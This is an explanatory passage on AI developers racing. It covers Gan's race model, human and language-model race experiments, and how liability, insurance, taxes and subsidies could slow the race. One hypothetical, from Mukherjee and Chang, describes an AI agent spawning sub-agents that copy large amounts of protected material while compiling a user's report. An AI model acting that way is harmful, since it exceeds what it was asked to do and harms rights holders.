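The common rule in Gan's model is the one that would be best for the three laboratories, so the 69 months is not an estimate of the best speed for society. It leaves out harm to everybody else, which would be a reason to go even slower, and what customers lose when better models arrive later, which would be a reason to go faster.

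### How much of the pressure comes from the contest

If speed stopped affecting who wins the prize, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%, a drop of 63 percentage points. A common rule would lower it by 69 points, so by this measure the contest for the prize accounts for 91% of the difference a common rule would make.

But Gan also does the calculation in the other order. If each laboratory first had to count all the hazard its own research adds, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 33% with the contest still running. Removing the contest after that would close only the last 39% of the gap. Neither order is more correct, because the two forces multiply. A laboratory that ignores two-thirds of the hazard weighs everything it gains from speed, including the prize, three times as heavily.

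The contest's share also depends on how dangerous full-speed development is:

| Share of the gap due to the contest | 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed | 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

A range from 20% to 91% is too wide to show whether a government should concentrate on the prize or on making developers pay for risk. The figures also all depend on inputs that Gan says describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan simply assumes that racing laboratories spend 50% of their compute on capability research.

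That assumption determines the size of the contest, because Gan chooses κ so that three racing laboratories end up at exactly 50%. The contest therefore accounts for whatever discounting and the hazard borne by others don't explain. If real developers also hurry because of impatient investors, rivalry between countries or excitement about the technology, the method would attribute that haste to the contest for the prize.

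The estimate would be wrong in the same way if developers thought the danger was small. The laboratories in the model know that racing brings a 75% chance of catastrophe, so only a very strong motive could keep them racing. At a 10% chance, a month's delay reduces the total hazard by 0.63%, which is less than the 0.75% a laboratory would demand even with no contest. Discounting and the hazard it does not bear would then be enough to push the laboratory past 50%. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the chance at 5 to 10%, although he points out that the chance given a full-speed takeoff should be higher than a general estimate. Explaining why a laboratory is racing therefore requires knowing what its leaders believe about the danger as well as what they hope to win.

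The calibration breaks down completely in several cases, meaning that no value of κ makes 50% a stable choice:

- The chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, so the other two motives already push laboratories beyond 50%.
- The takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. The same total danger is then packed into fewer months, and a laboratory that slows down spends longer exposed to it. With rivals at 50%, it does better either by nearly stopping or by going as fast as it can.
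- More than about 79% of the danger comes from having capable models in use, as opposed to training stronger ones. Delay then prolongs most of the danger.
- A 12-month pause at the start would still leave a chance of catastrophe above about 49%. The baseline figure is 40%.

A short takeoff is plausible, since the median forecasts that Gan cites for this period run from 9 to 18 months. The race can also persist when the calibration fails. If κ stays at its baseline value and the takeoff takes 9 or 12 months, laboratories spend 95% of their compute on capability research, the most the model allows.

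The results are also sensitive to κ. At the baseline, a laboratory a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level. If κ were half as large, racing laboratories would spend 8% on capability research and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%. If κ were twice as large, they would spend 95% and the chance of catastrophe would be 81%.

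Nobody seems to have measured this number for AI. First place on the Epoch Capabilities Index changes often, which suggests that a lead of a few weeks doesn't decide much. But a developer might still believe that whoever leads at the end will keep the market.

The number of competitors also has a large effect. With two laboratories instead of three, research falls to 11% and the chance of catastrophe to 53%. With four or five, research reaches the 95% limit. For these figures, Gan assumes that extra laboratories don't add danger if everyone keeps to the same speed. If each laboratory does add danger, laboratories may slow down as their number grows, though the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

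In Gan's model, each laboratory also picks one research share and keeps to it, so it can't threaten to speed up if a rival does. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can make this threat, and it sustains pacing in their middle region. Gan's figures may therefore exaggerate how much developers would race without a binding rule, at least where they can see what their rivals are doing.

### How people behave in a race

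Models rest on assumptions about how players respond to incentives, and an experiment can test whether people respond that way. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each person ran an imaginary company that competed with one other company.

In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a player's company forward 1 step and Unsafe moved it 1.5. Unsafe also paid more straight away. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each, while a player who chose Unsafe against a Safe rival earned 2.4 and left the rival with 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The company in front at the end won 100 units, worth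 £2, and tied companies split the prize.

Only the winner, or both players in a tie, risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned. A player's probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often with a 90% cap than with a 60% cap, and a person's general willingness to take risks, measured with a separate choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. The results supported neither prediction.

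| Highest possible risk of a setback | Participants analysed | Average share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

The researchers added the 10% version afterwards, because their revised model predicted a clearer difference at low risk. People did choose Unsafe more often in this version, but the difference was no longer statistically significant in regressions that controlled for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The researchers also ran the three versions at different times, and South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but only 23% of the 60% group. So this is weak evidence that a lower personal risk makes people less careful.

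The prize may help explain why the cap made so little difference, because it makes even a small lead over a rival worth a lot. In a nine-round race against someone who always chooses Safe, a player who does the same ties and earns 59 units. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins by half a step, and even with the 90% cap the chance of a setback is only 10%, so the expected earnings are about 99 units. But if both players choose Unsafe in every round, they tie and can expect only about 7 units each.

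Fernández Domingos and Han's main predictions were not supported, so they looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people tended to follow their rival. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one. This might be retaliation or fear of losing, but it might also partly reflect pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks anyway. In the preregistered analysis, which gives each pair its own baseline, the comparable association was less than half as strong and not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.057).

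The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often after a round in which both players had chosen Safe, but the difference was statistically significant only when the analysis included each player's first choice (*p* = 0.048, against 0.113 without it). Fernández Domingos and Han describe these findings as exploratory and warn against interpreting them as causal. A new experiment that randomly gave some players a head start would be a much better test.

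### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave this game to seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Fernández Domingos and Han co-wrote the paper, so it isn't an independent replication. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 33% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average at 54%.

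Even when their averages were similar, people and models played differently. People used a wide variety of strategies, while most of the models used only a few. The best predictor of a person's next choice was the rival's last move. The best predictor for GPT-5-nano was the distance between the two companies, and for two of the Gemini models it was the level of risk.

Pham and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt describing the company executive's attitude to risk. Changing it from the most cautious version to the most risk-seeking raised the share of Unsafe choices by between 50.5 and 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured attitude to risk had almost no relation to how they played.

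It is also doubtful that every model could follow the game. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97.4% of the time, but worked out how a round's choices changed the state of the race only 22.2% of the time. This result shows that sensible-looking moves are poor evidence of understanding, but not that the seven models were confused, since Qwen was not one of them.

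Pham and colleagues also ran races between three, four and five copies of two OpenAI models. Unsafe play didn't rise steadily with the number of players. GPT-5-nano's rate was 16.2% with three players, 26.8% with four and 21.9% with five. These results are weak evidence about Gan's prediction that laboratories race harder when there are more of them, because adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the prompt. A government that simulated an AI race with language models would probably learn more about the models and the wording of its prompts than about the pressure on companies.

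### From games to real developers

In the experiments, a setback harms only the player who took the risk, whereas racing to develop AI is a public problem because it also endangers others. The experiments therefore test how people respond to a contest and to a rival's behaviour, but not whether people would be more careful if a shared catastrophe threatened everyone.

Real developers also compete for years, talk to each other in public, answer to boards and regulators, and have reputations to protect. Some of these differences should encourage restraint, but other differences, such as prizes worth billions of dollars instead of £2, could easily make the pressure stronger. The human experiment makes it somewhat more plausible that one company's shortcut leads to another's, but it provides no usable estimate of how often that happens in the AI industry.

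Developers' statements are also hard to interpret. Fudenberg and Koh report that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for pacing in September 2026 and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Leaders in Fudenberg and Koh's middle region would say this, because they would slow down if they trusted their rivals to do the same. The three laboratories in the invented example would also say it, because they would all prefer a general slowdown, but each would break a voluntary one. Some critics suspect that established firms mainly want protection from competitors.

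A developer's behaviour when it has little to fear from rivals would be more informative. If it slows down once it has a comfortable lead or good evidence that others have slowed, mistrust was probably a large part of the problem, and reliable information about rivals might solve much of it. If it carries on at full speed, either the gains from speed are worth having whatever rivals do, or its leaders don't believe the danger is serious.

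For a decision such as whether to delay a release by three months for more testing, a regulator could try to estimate the same four numbers as in the invented example. It could roughly estimate the total gain from speed using the developer's own sales forecasts with and without the delay. Data on where new customers come from would help it estimate how much of that gain is rivals' loss. The developer's assets and insurance would limit the share of the damage it could pay.

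The added risk of an accident would be by far the least certain of the four. In the example, though, any value from 0.1 to 5 percentage points would still mean that each laboratory gains by moving fast while society loses. The regulator would need a much better estimate to decide how large a charge to impose.

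## Making developers and users pay for the risk: liability and insurance

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. It can change a decision before any harm occurs, because a company that would have to pay for an accident will count the expected payment as a cost. If an accident would cost the company $1 billion, a precaution that lowers the chance of the accident by one percentage point is worth $10 million to it.

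In the example of the three laboratories, each gains $3 billion by moving fast and adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of a $1 trillion accident. If the laboratory that causes the accident must pay for all of the damage, and can afford to, moving fast has an expected cost of $5 billion. A laboratory that speeds up then has an expected net loss of $2 billion whatever its rivals do, so all three move slowly.

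Even full liability leaves some of the conflict in place, because $2.5 billion of the gain still comes from rivals, and courts don't award damages for customers lost to fair competition. Under full liability, a laboratory holds back when the added risk exceeds 0.3 percentage points, instead of 6. But society loses when the added risk exceeds 0.05 points, so laboratories still race when they shouldn't if the added risk is between 0.05 and 0.3 points. Because the contest for the prize causes this gap, some proposals combine liability with prize sharing.

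### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, someone who causes harm pays only if they took less than reasonable care. Under strict liability they pay however careful they were.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm can earn $15 million by deploying an AI agent that has a 3% chance of causing $1 billion of damage. A $10 million test would cut the chance to 1%. The test is worthwhile because it reduces the expected damage from $30 million to $10 million. A court that applied the negligence rule perfectly would hold the firm liable only if it skipped the test, so the firm runs the test, deploys the agent and keeps $5 million. The remaining $10 million of expected damage falls on other people, and society is $5 million worse off than if the firm had never deployed the agent. Under strict liability the firm would also have to pay for that damage, so it would not deploy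 the agent.

The legal economist Steven Shavell argues in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that strict liability gives people a reason to consider how much of a risky activity they do, as well as how carefully they do it. For AI, the amount of activity includes how many agents a firm deploys and how many powerful models a laboratory trains.

Negligence has another weakness when companies race. Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that courts largely compare a company's behaviour with the best practices of its industry, although in theory they compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. If all three laboratories cut their testing by the same amount, a court might find that none of them was negligent, and the expected payment would be close to zero.

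Strict liability can also discourage useful work. A developer that pays for all the harm from its models but collects only part of their benefit will hold back some models that would have done more good than harm. The case for strict liability is strongest for large accidents that hurt bystanders. It is weaker when a chatbot gives its customers bad advice, because they can switch to another one, which already gives developers some reason to avoid that kind of harm.

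### Choosing between liability and regulation

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations that determine which approach is better for society.

| Consideration | Favours liability | Favours regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The company knows more than the authorities | The authorities know more than the company |
| Ability to pay | The company can pay for all the harm | The harm could exceed its assets |
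| Chance of escaping suit | Victims can identify who harmed them | Harm is spread out, delayed or hard to trace |
| Administrative cost | Accidents are rare, so there are few cases | Checking a simple rule costs less than many lawsuits |

The administrative costs of liability, as Shavell counts them, include legal services, the time of the people involved and the running of the courts.

For frontier AI, these considerations conflict. Liability makes better use of knowledge, because almost all the relevant expertise is inside the industry. Regulation is better suited to accidents large enough to bankrupt a developer, because the developer could not pay for all the harm, and to harms that build up from thousands of sources, because those responsible may never be sued. Liability is probably cheaper to administer for rare accidents, though a lawsuit about the inner workings of a large model would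 be expensive.

Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), concludes that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on either alone. In its model, regulators make mistakes because they know too little, while companies take too little care because they might not be sued or might be unable to pay. A regulator can therefore require the precautions it is sure about, and liability gives a developer that knows of further dangers a reason to do more. Liability would not provide that reason if a company could defeat any lawsuit by showing that it had followed the regulations.

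### When the damage exceeds the company's assets

A company is judgment-proof if its assets are too small to pay for the harm it could cause. If courts can take only $200 billion from a laboratory that causes the $1 trillion accident, its expected liability from moving fast falls from $5 billion to $1 billion, and moving fast is again profitable by about $2 billion. Subtracting the laboratory's own expected damage would lower this profit by at most $0.25 billion. The laboratory would need $600 billion of assets within the courts' reach for liability to cancel its gain. Larger awards would make no difference, because the laboratory already can't pay $1 trillion.

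Trout reports strong evidence from studies of environmental damage that companies take less care when they can't pay for the harm they cause. Limited assets can sometimes make a company more careful, because if it goes bankrupt, the money it spent on precautions would otherwise have gone to its victims. Trout notes that this effect matters little when the accident is very unlikely.

Trout asks whether AI developers could survive an unexpected bill of $20 billion, which he takes to be about the most that commercial insurers could cover. Using figures from mid-2025, he concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay, that startups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to by raising more money. Those figures are out of date. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025, and Reuters reported in September 2026 that it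 was trying to raise money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

A high valuation protects victims less than it appears to, because it depends mostly on profits that investors expect in the future. An accident serious enough to cause an enormous claim could wipe out much of that value before the victims won their case. The $20 billion test also reflects what insurers can cover, not how much damage AI could do. Even a company with several hundred billion dollars of net assets would be judgment-proof against a $1 trillion claim.

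Liability can deter less when lawsuits come long after the harmful act, just as it can when a company is too poor to pay. Workers breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s, and the most expensive lawsuits came decades later, when some of the companies responsible no longer existed. If damage from AI builds up slowly, a startup that expects to be sold or closed within five years has little reason to worry about a lawsuit twenty years from now.

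### Punitive damages for a catastrophe that hasn't happened

A court can't collect full damages after a catastrophe that ruins the developer, but it can collect after a smaller accident. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil therefore proposes using punitive damages, which are damages on top of compensation for the victims. If a smaller accident shows that the developer was also risking an uninsurable catastrophe, the developer would have to pay for that risk too.

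Suppose that moving fast also adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a smaller accident that does $2 billion of damage. The laboratory with $200 billion of assets leaves $4 billion of expected damage from the larger accident unpaid. If the court adds $80 billion of punitive damages after the smaller accident, the expected cost of moving fast rises by 5% of $80 billion, or $4 billion, which equals the unpaid amount. The laboratory then slows down without anyone having to collect $1 trillion from it.

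But the court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't occur. If speed might add from 0.1 to 5 percentage points to that chance, the correct punitive award could be anywhere from $16 billion to $800 billion. The method also requires smaller accidents that have similar causes to the catastrophe and happen often enough. If speed added only 1 percentage point to the chance of the smaller accident, the award would have to be $400 billion, more than the laboratory has.

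American law is a further obstacle to the $80 billion award, which is 40 times the compensation. Courts generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can make a judgment-proof company pay for risk before an accident. A startup with $1 billion of assets that adds the same 0.5 percentage points to the chance of the $1 trillion accident faces an expected liability cost of $5 million. If the law requires it to carry $20 billion of cover, a premium that matches the risk would be at least $100 million, and the startup can reduce that premium by convincing the insurer that it has become safer. The insurance has to be compulsory because no company would choose to pay $100 million to avoid an expected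 loss of $5 million.

The same requirement would have little effect on a laboratory that already has $200 billion at stake. The $20 billion of cover would add to those assets, raising the total expected payment only from $1 billion to $1.1 billion. Trout also concludes that insurance would probably do little to make the largest developers less judgment-proof. His case for insuring them depends instead on what insurers would do to prevent accidents.

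The claim that insurance reduces harm is controversial, because policyholders may take less care to avoid accidents that their insurer will pay for, an effect economists call moral hazard. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's inspections, conditions and pricing prevent more harm than moral hazard causes.

Trout argues that this is most likely under the following conditions:

- Companies were taking too little care to begin with, for example because of competition or overconfidence.
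- The risk is a large accident that injures outsiders. Insurers give large policies much more attention than small ones, and according to people in the industry the extra attention begins at around $100 million of cover.
- There are only a few policyholders, so that the insurer can afford to examine each one.
- The insurer specialises in the industry and has little competition. Otherwise rivals can copy its safety research or take the customers it has made safer.
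- Liability is clear and strict. When companies can escape liability by arguing about fault, an insurer may find it cheaper to hire lawyers than to prevent harm.

The evidence on pollution fits this pattern. Trout cites studies in which insurance reduced large accidents such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, while insurance for small, frequent pollution had a weak effect or made matters worse.

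He therefore recommends requiring only the few most advanced developers to insure, and only against named catastrophes, but with cover of perhaps $2 billion or more. The insurer could not exclude attacks on critical infrastructure or harm from biological weapons. Developers could not use a pure captive, which is an insurance company that a firm sets up to cover only itself, because it would do almost nothing to correct the firm's judgment.

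At present, insurers probably would not sell this cover. On the basis of conversations with them, Trout expects a few to offer up to a few hundred million dollars at a yearly premium of 6–10% of the limit, and expects the market to fail much above $500 million. A government that required cover nobody sells would in effect be banning frontier development. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could benefit from such a requirement. He says that the company did not fund the research.)

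### The nuclear model

The United States faced the same problem with nuclear power. Electricity companies largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers didn't offer any. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to carry insurance, directed claims to them, and provided government money for losses beyond the insured amount. Insurers then pooled their funds in American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more to insure those it considers more dangerous. Since 1975, all operators have also had to contribute after a serious accident at any plant.

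Trout has proposed similar rules for a narrow set of AI catastrophes that harm people other than customers. A developer's liability would be strict, so victims would not have to prove fault, and limited, so insurers would know the most they could lose. It would also be exclusive, so victims could claim only from the developer and insurers could concentrate their money on covering that developer.

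The limit brings back part of the judgment-proof problem. Insurance and operators' contributions under Price-Anderson total roughly $16 billion, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. With that limit, the expected payment for moving fast in the three-laboratory example would be only $80 million, against a gain of $3 billion. Trout replies that precautions probably don't increase much once potential damages are high enough. This is plausible for a company that a $16 billion bill would ruin, but much less plausible for one that could pay it from a year's profits. Exclusive liability would also leave a careless user of the model with less to lose.

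Nuclear insurers seem to have judged the risk well. According to a 1981 study that Trout cites, their premiums implied one serious accident in about 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report had estimated one in 20,000 years. A 1992 analysis of actual events found that the insurers were closer to the truth.

It is harder to show that the insurers made reactors safer, because a government regulator inspected the same plants, and after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 the operators created their own body to enforce standards. Reactors also change slowly. An insurer that took two years to understand a reactor would still be insuring much the same machine, while an AI developer would probably have replaced its model several times in that time.

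After Three Mile Island, the operators also formed a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Trout thinks a mutual would be the best arrangement for AI developers. Each member would have a direct interest in preventing accidents at the others, and the mutual could borrow its members' engineers, who know more about the technology than any outside insurer. Most of the well-known cases of insurers successfully acting as regulators involve mutuals. If developers refused to cooperate, Trout would want the government to require insurance companies to form a joint pool, which would cost more and probably prevent fewer accidents.

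A mutual with so few members can't spread risk far. If five developers each bought $2 billion of cover at 5% a year, a single full claim would use up four years of everyone's premiums. The members might also share the same blind spots, since they train similar models under similar competitive pressure. And rivals who meet to agree on safety rules could also agree on rules that keep newcomers out. Outside reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) and a regulator could reduce these problems, but then the mutual would depend less on the developers' knowledge and goodwill.

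### What cyber insurance suggests

Cyber insurance is a closer match for AI, because the technology changes quickly and one flaw can affect thousands of customers. According to Trout, insurers have priced the total risk fairly well. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost them $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of the premiums they collected that year. Payouts rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to the sudden move to remote work during the pandemic, but later returned to their earlier level.

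Cyber insurance has been profitable, but those results don't show that it has made companies more secure. Insurers kept their losses down partly by refusing to cover many kinds of catastrophe. Trout also cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who find that insurers struggle to tell well-defended companies from badly defended ones, and that the lawyers insurers hire after a breach sometimes hide damaging information.

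Trout replies that insurers don't have to measure each company's risk precisely. They can refuse to cover companies that lack basic protections, as cyber insurers do with multi-factor authentication, and they can charge more to companies that deploy more agents. Such crude pricing would discourage some reckless expansion, but developers would get little credit for safety work that outsiders can't observe.

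AI insurers would also have trouble spreading their risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one faulty model could produce claims from a large part of the market at once. Selling more policies protects an insurer against unrelated accidents, but it increases the insurer's losses in a year when a shared fault affects all its customers. For example, if a fault cost each of a thousand insured firms $1 million, their insurer would owe $1 billion. If it had sold ten times as many policies, it would owe $10 billion.

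Most of the AI risk that insurers already carry falls under general policies that don't mention AI or charge for it, and some insurers have begun to exclude it. Trout and colleagues, who include insurance professionals and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, think the industry could provide billions of dollars in explicit AI cover by 2030 if it shares data and standards. For the largest risks, like the collapse of critical infrastructure, they suggest special arrangements such as government support and a mutual insurer owned by AI developers.

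Covering routine accidents looks easier. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose setting premiums using logs of what an agent does, the customer's assets and the task, since the same agent might be harmless in a test environment and cause huge losses in a bank. With simulated customers, this method reduced the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569 per task. No real claims history exists yet, so the simulated losses came from rules that the researchers wrote, and the improvement is weak evidence of accuracy in a real market. They also conclude that an agent can be insured only for a defined job with limited permissions, not for general-purpose use. Their method requires detailed logs, so the insurer would have to monitor how firms use their agents.

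### Proving who caused the harm

A victim usually has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's act. This test works badly when many people contribute to the harm. Any driver sued over a flood could truthfully answer that the climate would have warmed just as much if she had stayed at home.

Sometimes one of many similar companies must have caused an injury, but nobody can tell which. *Causation and Forseeability* (Ben-Shahar, 1997) discusses two ways to handle this uncertainty. Under a threshold rule, a company pays in full if it is more likely than not to have caused the harm, and otherwise pays nothing. If ten companies are equally likely to have caused $1 billion of harm, each has a 10% chance of being responsible, so none pays. Under proportional liability, each would pay 10% of the damages, or $100 million.

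The California Supreme Court adopted a form of proportional liability in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Many companies had sold the drug DES to pregnant women, some of whose daughters later developed cancer. The daughters could not find out which company had made the pills their mothers took decades earlier. The court allowed them to recover damages from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share, unless the manufacturer could prove that it had not made those pills.

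Market-share liability works less well for AI because AI systems differ in how dangerous they are. The DES pills were essentially identical, so a company's sales were a fair measure of the harm it had probably done. If an AI company with 10% of the market spends $30 million on a safeguard that prevents $100 million of harm, its own payment falls by only $10 million. Its competitors receive the rest of the benefit, so doing nothing is cheaper for the company. A court could avoid this by dividing the damages according to measured risk, but it would need reliable evidence of how dangerous each system was.

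Ordinary liability may be enough when firms deploy agents with weak safeguards, because investigators can often use good logs to identify the agent that caused the damage. But liability has almost no role when people gradually hand over decisions to AI, because no single decision is wrongful and no victim can point to the one that harmed them. Trout gives the example of local newsrooms that closed because of advertising markets and social media algorithms, where it is unclear who should sue whom, or for what.

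### Dividing the blame among developer, deployer and user

Even when one system clearly caused the harm, several companies may have shaped what it did. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, describe a user who asks an AI agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates other agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. Nobody can sue the agents, because they are not legal persons. The user can say he asked for something lawful, and the developer can say it sold a general-purpose tool.

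Mukherjee and Chang suggest that courts treat the goals such a system pursued as evidence of what the people behind it intended, its ability to predict consequences as evidence of what they could have foreseen, and its safeguards as evidence of how much care they took. A court would then draw a diagram of who influenced what and divide responsibility among the developer, any company that retrained the model, the firm that deployed it and the user. This gives the court an orderly way to ask questions, but the answers still depend on judgment. For example, an agent's poor prediction could be due to a careless developer or to a task that nobody could have foreseen.

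Economists would assign the cost of a harm to whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. That is usually the developer for a flaw in the model, the deploying firm for giving an agent access it didn't need, and the user for deliberate misuse. Contracts often assign the cost differently. Xu and colleagues note that providers commonly disclaim responsibility for losses from an agent's mistakes, which leaves their customers to bear them.

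Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models how such arrangements affect safety spending. One company provides an AI model to several competing firms, and the firms bear the cost of accidents. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each firm over the price of access. Competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, but the provider may invest too little because it gets only part of the savings. In an invented example, $10 million of safety training would save twenty firms $1 million each, or $20 million in total. If bargaining gives the provider only 40% of the savings, it gets back $8 million and doesn't do the training.

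Tsoy finds similar results when he makes the provider liable, presumably because the provider and the firms can adjust the price of access. In his model, a legal minimum level of safety does increase investment. A very strict minimum, though, could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. The model covers everyday errors, such as toxic or unqualified answers, but not catastrophes. It is therefore a reason to expect developers to underinvest in basic safety, but it doesn't show how they would respond to the threat of a ruinous lawsuit.

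### The law in October 2026

The European Union has no liability law specific to AI. The European Commission proposed one in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The main change to liability rules is Directive 2024/2853 on defective products, which applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

The directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for damage caused by a defect even if it was not negligent, and the maker of a defective component can be liable together with the maker of the finished product. A victim can then claim full compensation from either. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. This should help people harmed by AI models that even their developers don't fully understand.

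The directive leaves large gaps for these risks. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, or loss of data that they don't use for work at all. A firm whose agent deletes its customer database therefore can't claim. Free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. The directive also doesn't require developers to carry insurance, so it does nothing about those that can't pay damages.

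In the United States, liability for AI comes mainly from state law. People generally have a duty to take reasonable care, and sellers are liable for defective products, but the traditional definition of a product is tangible property. Courts have begun to decide to what extent software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to bring product liability claims against Character Technologies, but only to the extent that they concerned the design of its app. Her son had used the company's chatbot before he killed himself.

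California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault, so the law does not settle how to divide the blame.

Two bills introduced in Congress in 2025 would change AI developers' liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court. The RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits over errors made by professionals who use their systems, if the developers disclosed how the systems work.

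State laws on frontier developers rely more on penalties than on damages. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow safety plans for risks such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If a laboratory gained $3 billion by moving fast, a $1 million penalty would take away one three-thousandth of that gain.

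## Reducing the reward for being first: taxes, subsidies and shared prizes

In the three-laboratory example, full liability doesn't stop the race when the added risk is small, because most of the gain from speed comes at rivals' expense. If moving fast adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of the $1 trillion accident, a laboratory that pays the whole $1 billion of expected damage still gains $2 billion, even though society as a whole loses.

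To stop this race, a government has to charge more than the expected damage or make winning worth less.

### Taxing speed and compute

A Pigouvian tax equals the harm that an action does to other people. If it covered both the accident risk and the rivals' lost income, the tax here would be about $3.5 billion, and no laboratory would pay that to gain $3 billion. The government would collect it before any accident, so a laboratory couldn't avoid it by going bankrupt afterwards.

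The speed of AI development can't be measured directly, so the tax has to fall on something that accompanies it. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) suggests electricity use at data centres, carbon emissions from AI, or the FLOPs each company uses. It also describes a "token tax" on the output that AI companies sell to users, which Korinek and Lockwood proposed in 2025. A token tax could raise money, but it seems badly suited to slowing a race, because it makes serving customers more expensive and leaves training untaxed. A laboratory might respond by moving chips from serving customers to research.

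Taxes have practical advantages over newer kinds of regulation. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) points out that companies already know how to pay them, governments already know how to audit them, and the US Congress can pass them with a simple majority. Utilities already measure electricity use, and Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to the electricity that data centres use.

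Taxing AI computation is difficult because it is hard to separate from other computing, and companies may move it to places with lower taxes. The company that pays the tax may also pass the cost on. For example, a tax on data-centre owners would probably reach OpenAI and Anthropic as higher rent, and then their customers as higher prices.

A compute tax can also reduce safety, because safety research needs compute too. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who divide their spending between safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster, and performance, which helps them compete. When the developers are identical, a higher compute price makes them safer only if performance scales faster than safety as spending rises. It isn't obvious that real AI development meets this condition, so a government that wants to slow capability research would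 do better to tax that research separately. It would then have to check what each company used its chips for.

### Paying for safety

Subsidies avoid some of the political resistance to taxes. Eyal and Arbel (2025), in *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, argue that tax policy could do a lot for safety because companies now invest so much less in it than in capabilities. Taxpayers would pay for the subsidies, and officials would have to decide which work counts as safety research. A company could relabel work it was already doing, or accept the subsidy and cut its own safety budget by the same amount.

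The effect of a subsidy also depends on who receives it. In Jensen and colleagues' model, subsidising a developer that is much more careful than its rivals often makes the race safer, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more careful can often be harmful. One plausible reason is that the subsidy makes that developer a stronger competitor, and its rivals respond by spending more on performance.

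Even a subsidy that produces real safety research may lead developers to speed up. Suppose safety research becomes 25% more productive in Gan's model. If the three laboratories kept their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But they raise the share of compute they devote to capability research from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. The subsidy is still worthwhile in this case, but the faster race cancels about a quarter of its benefit.

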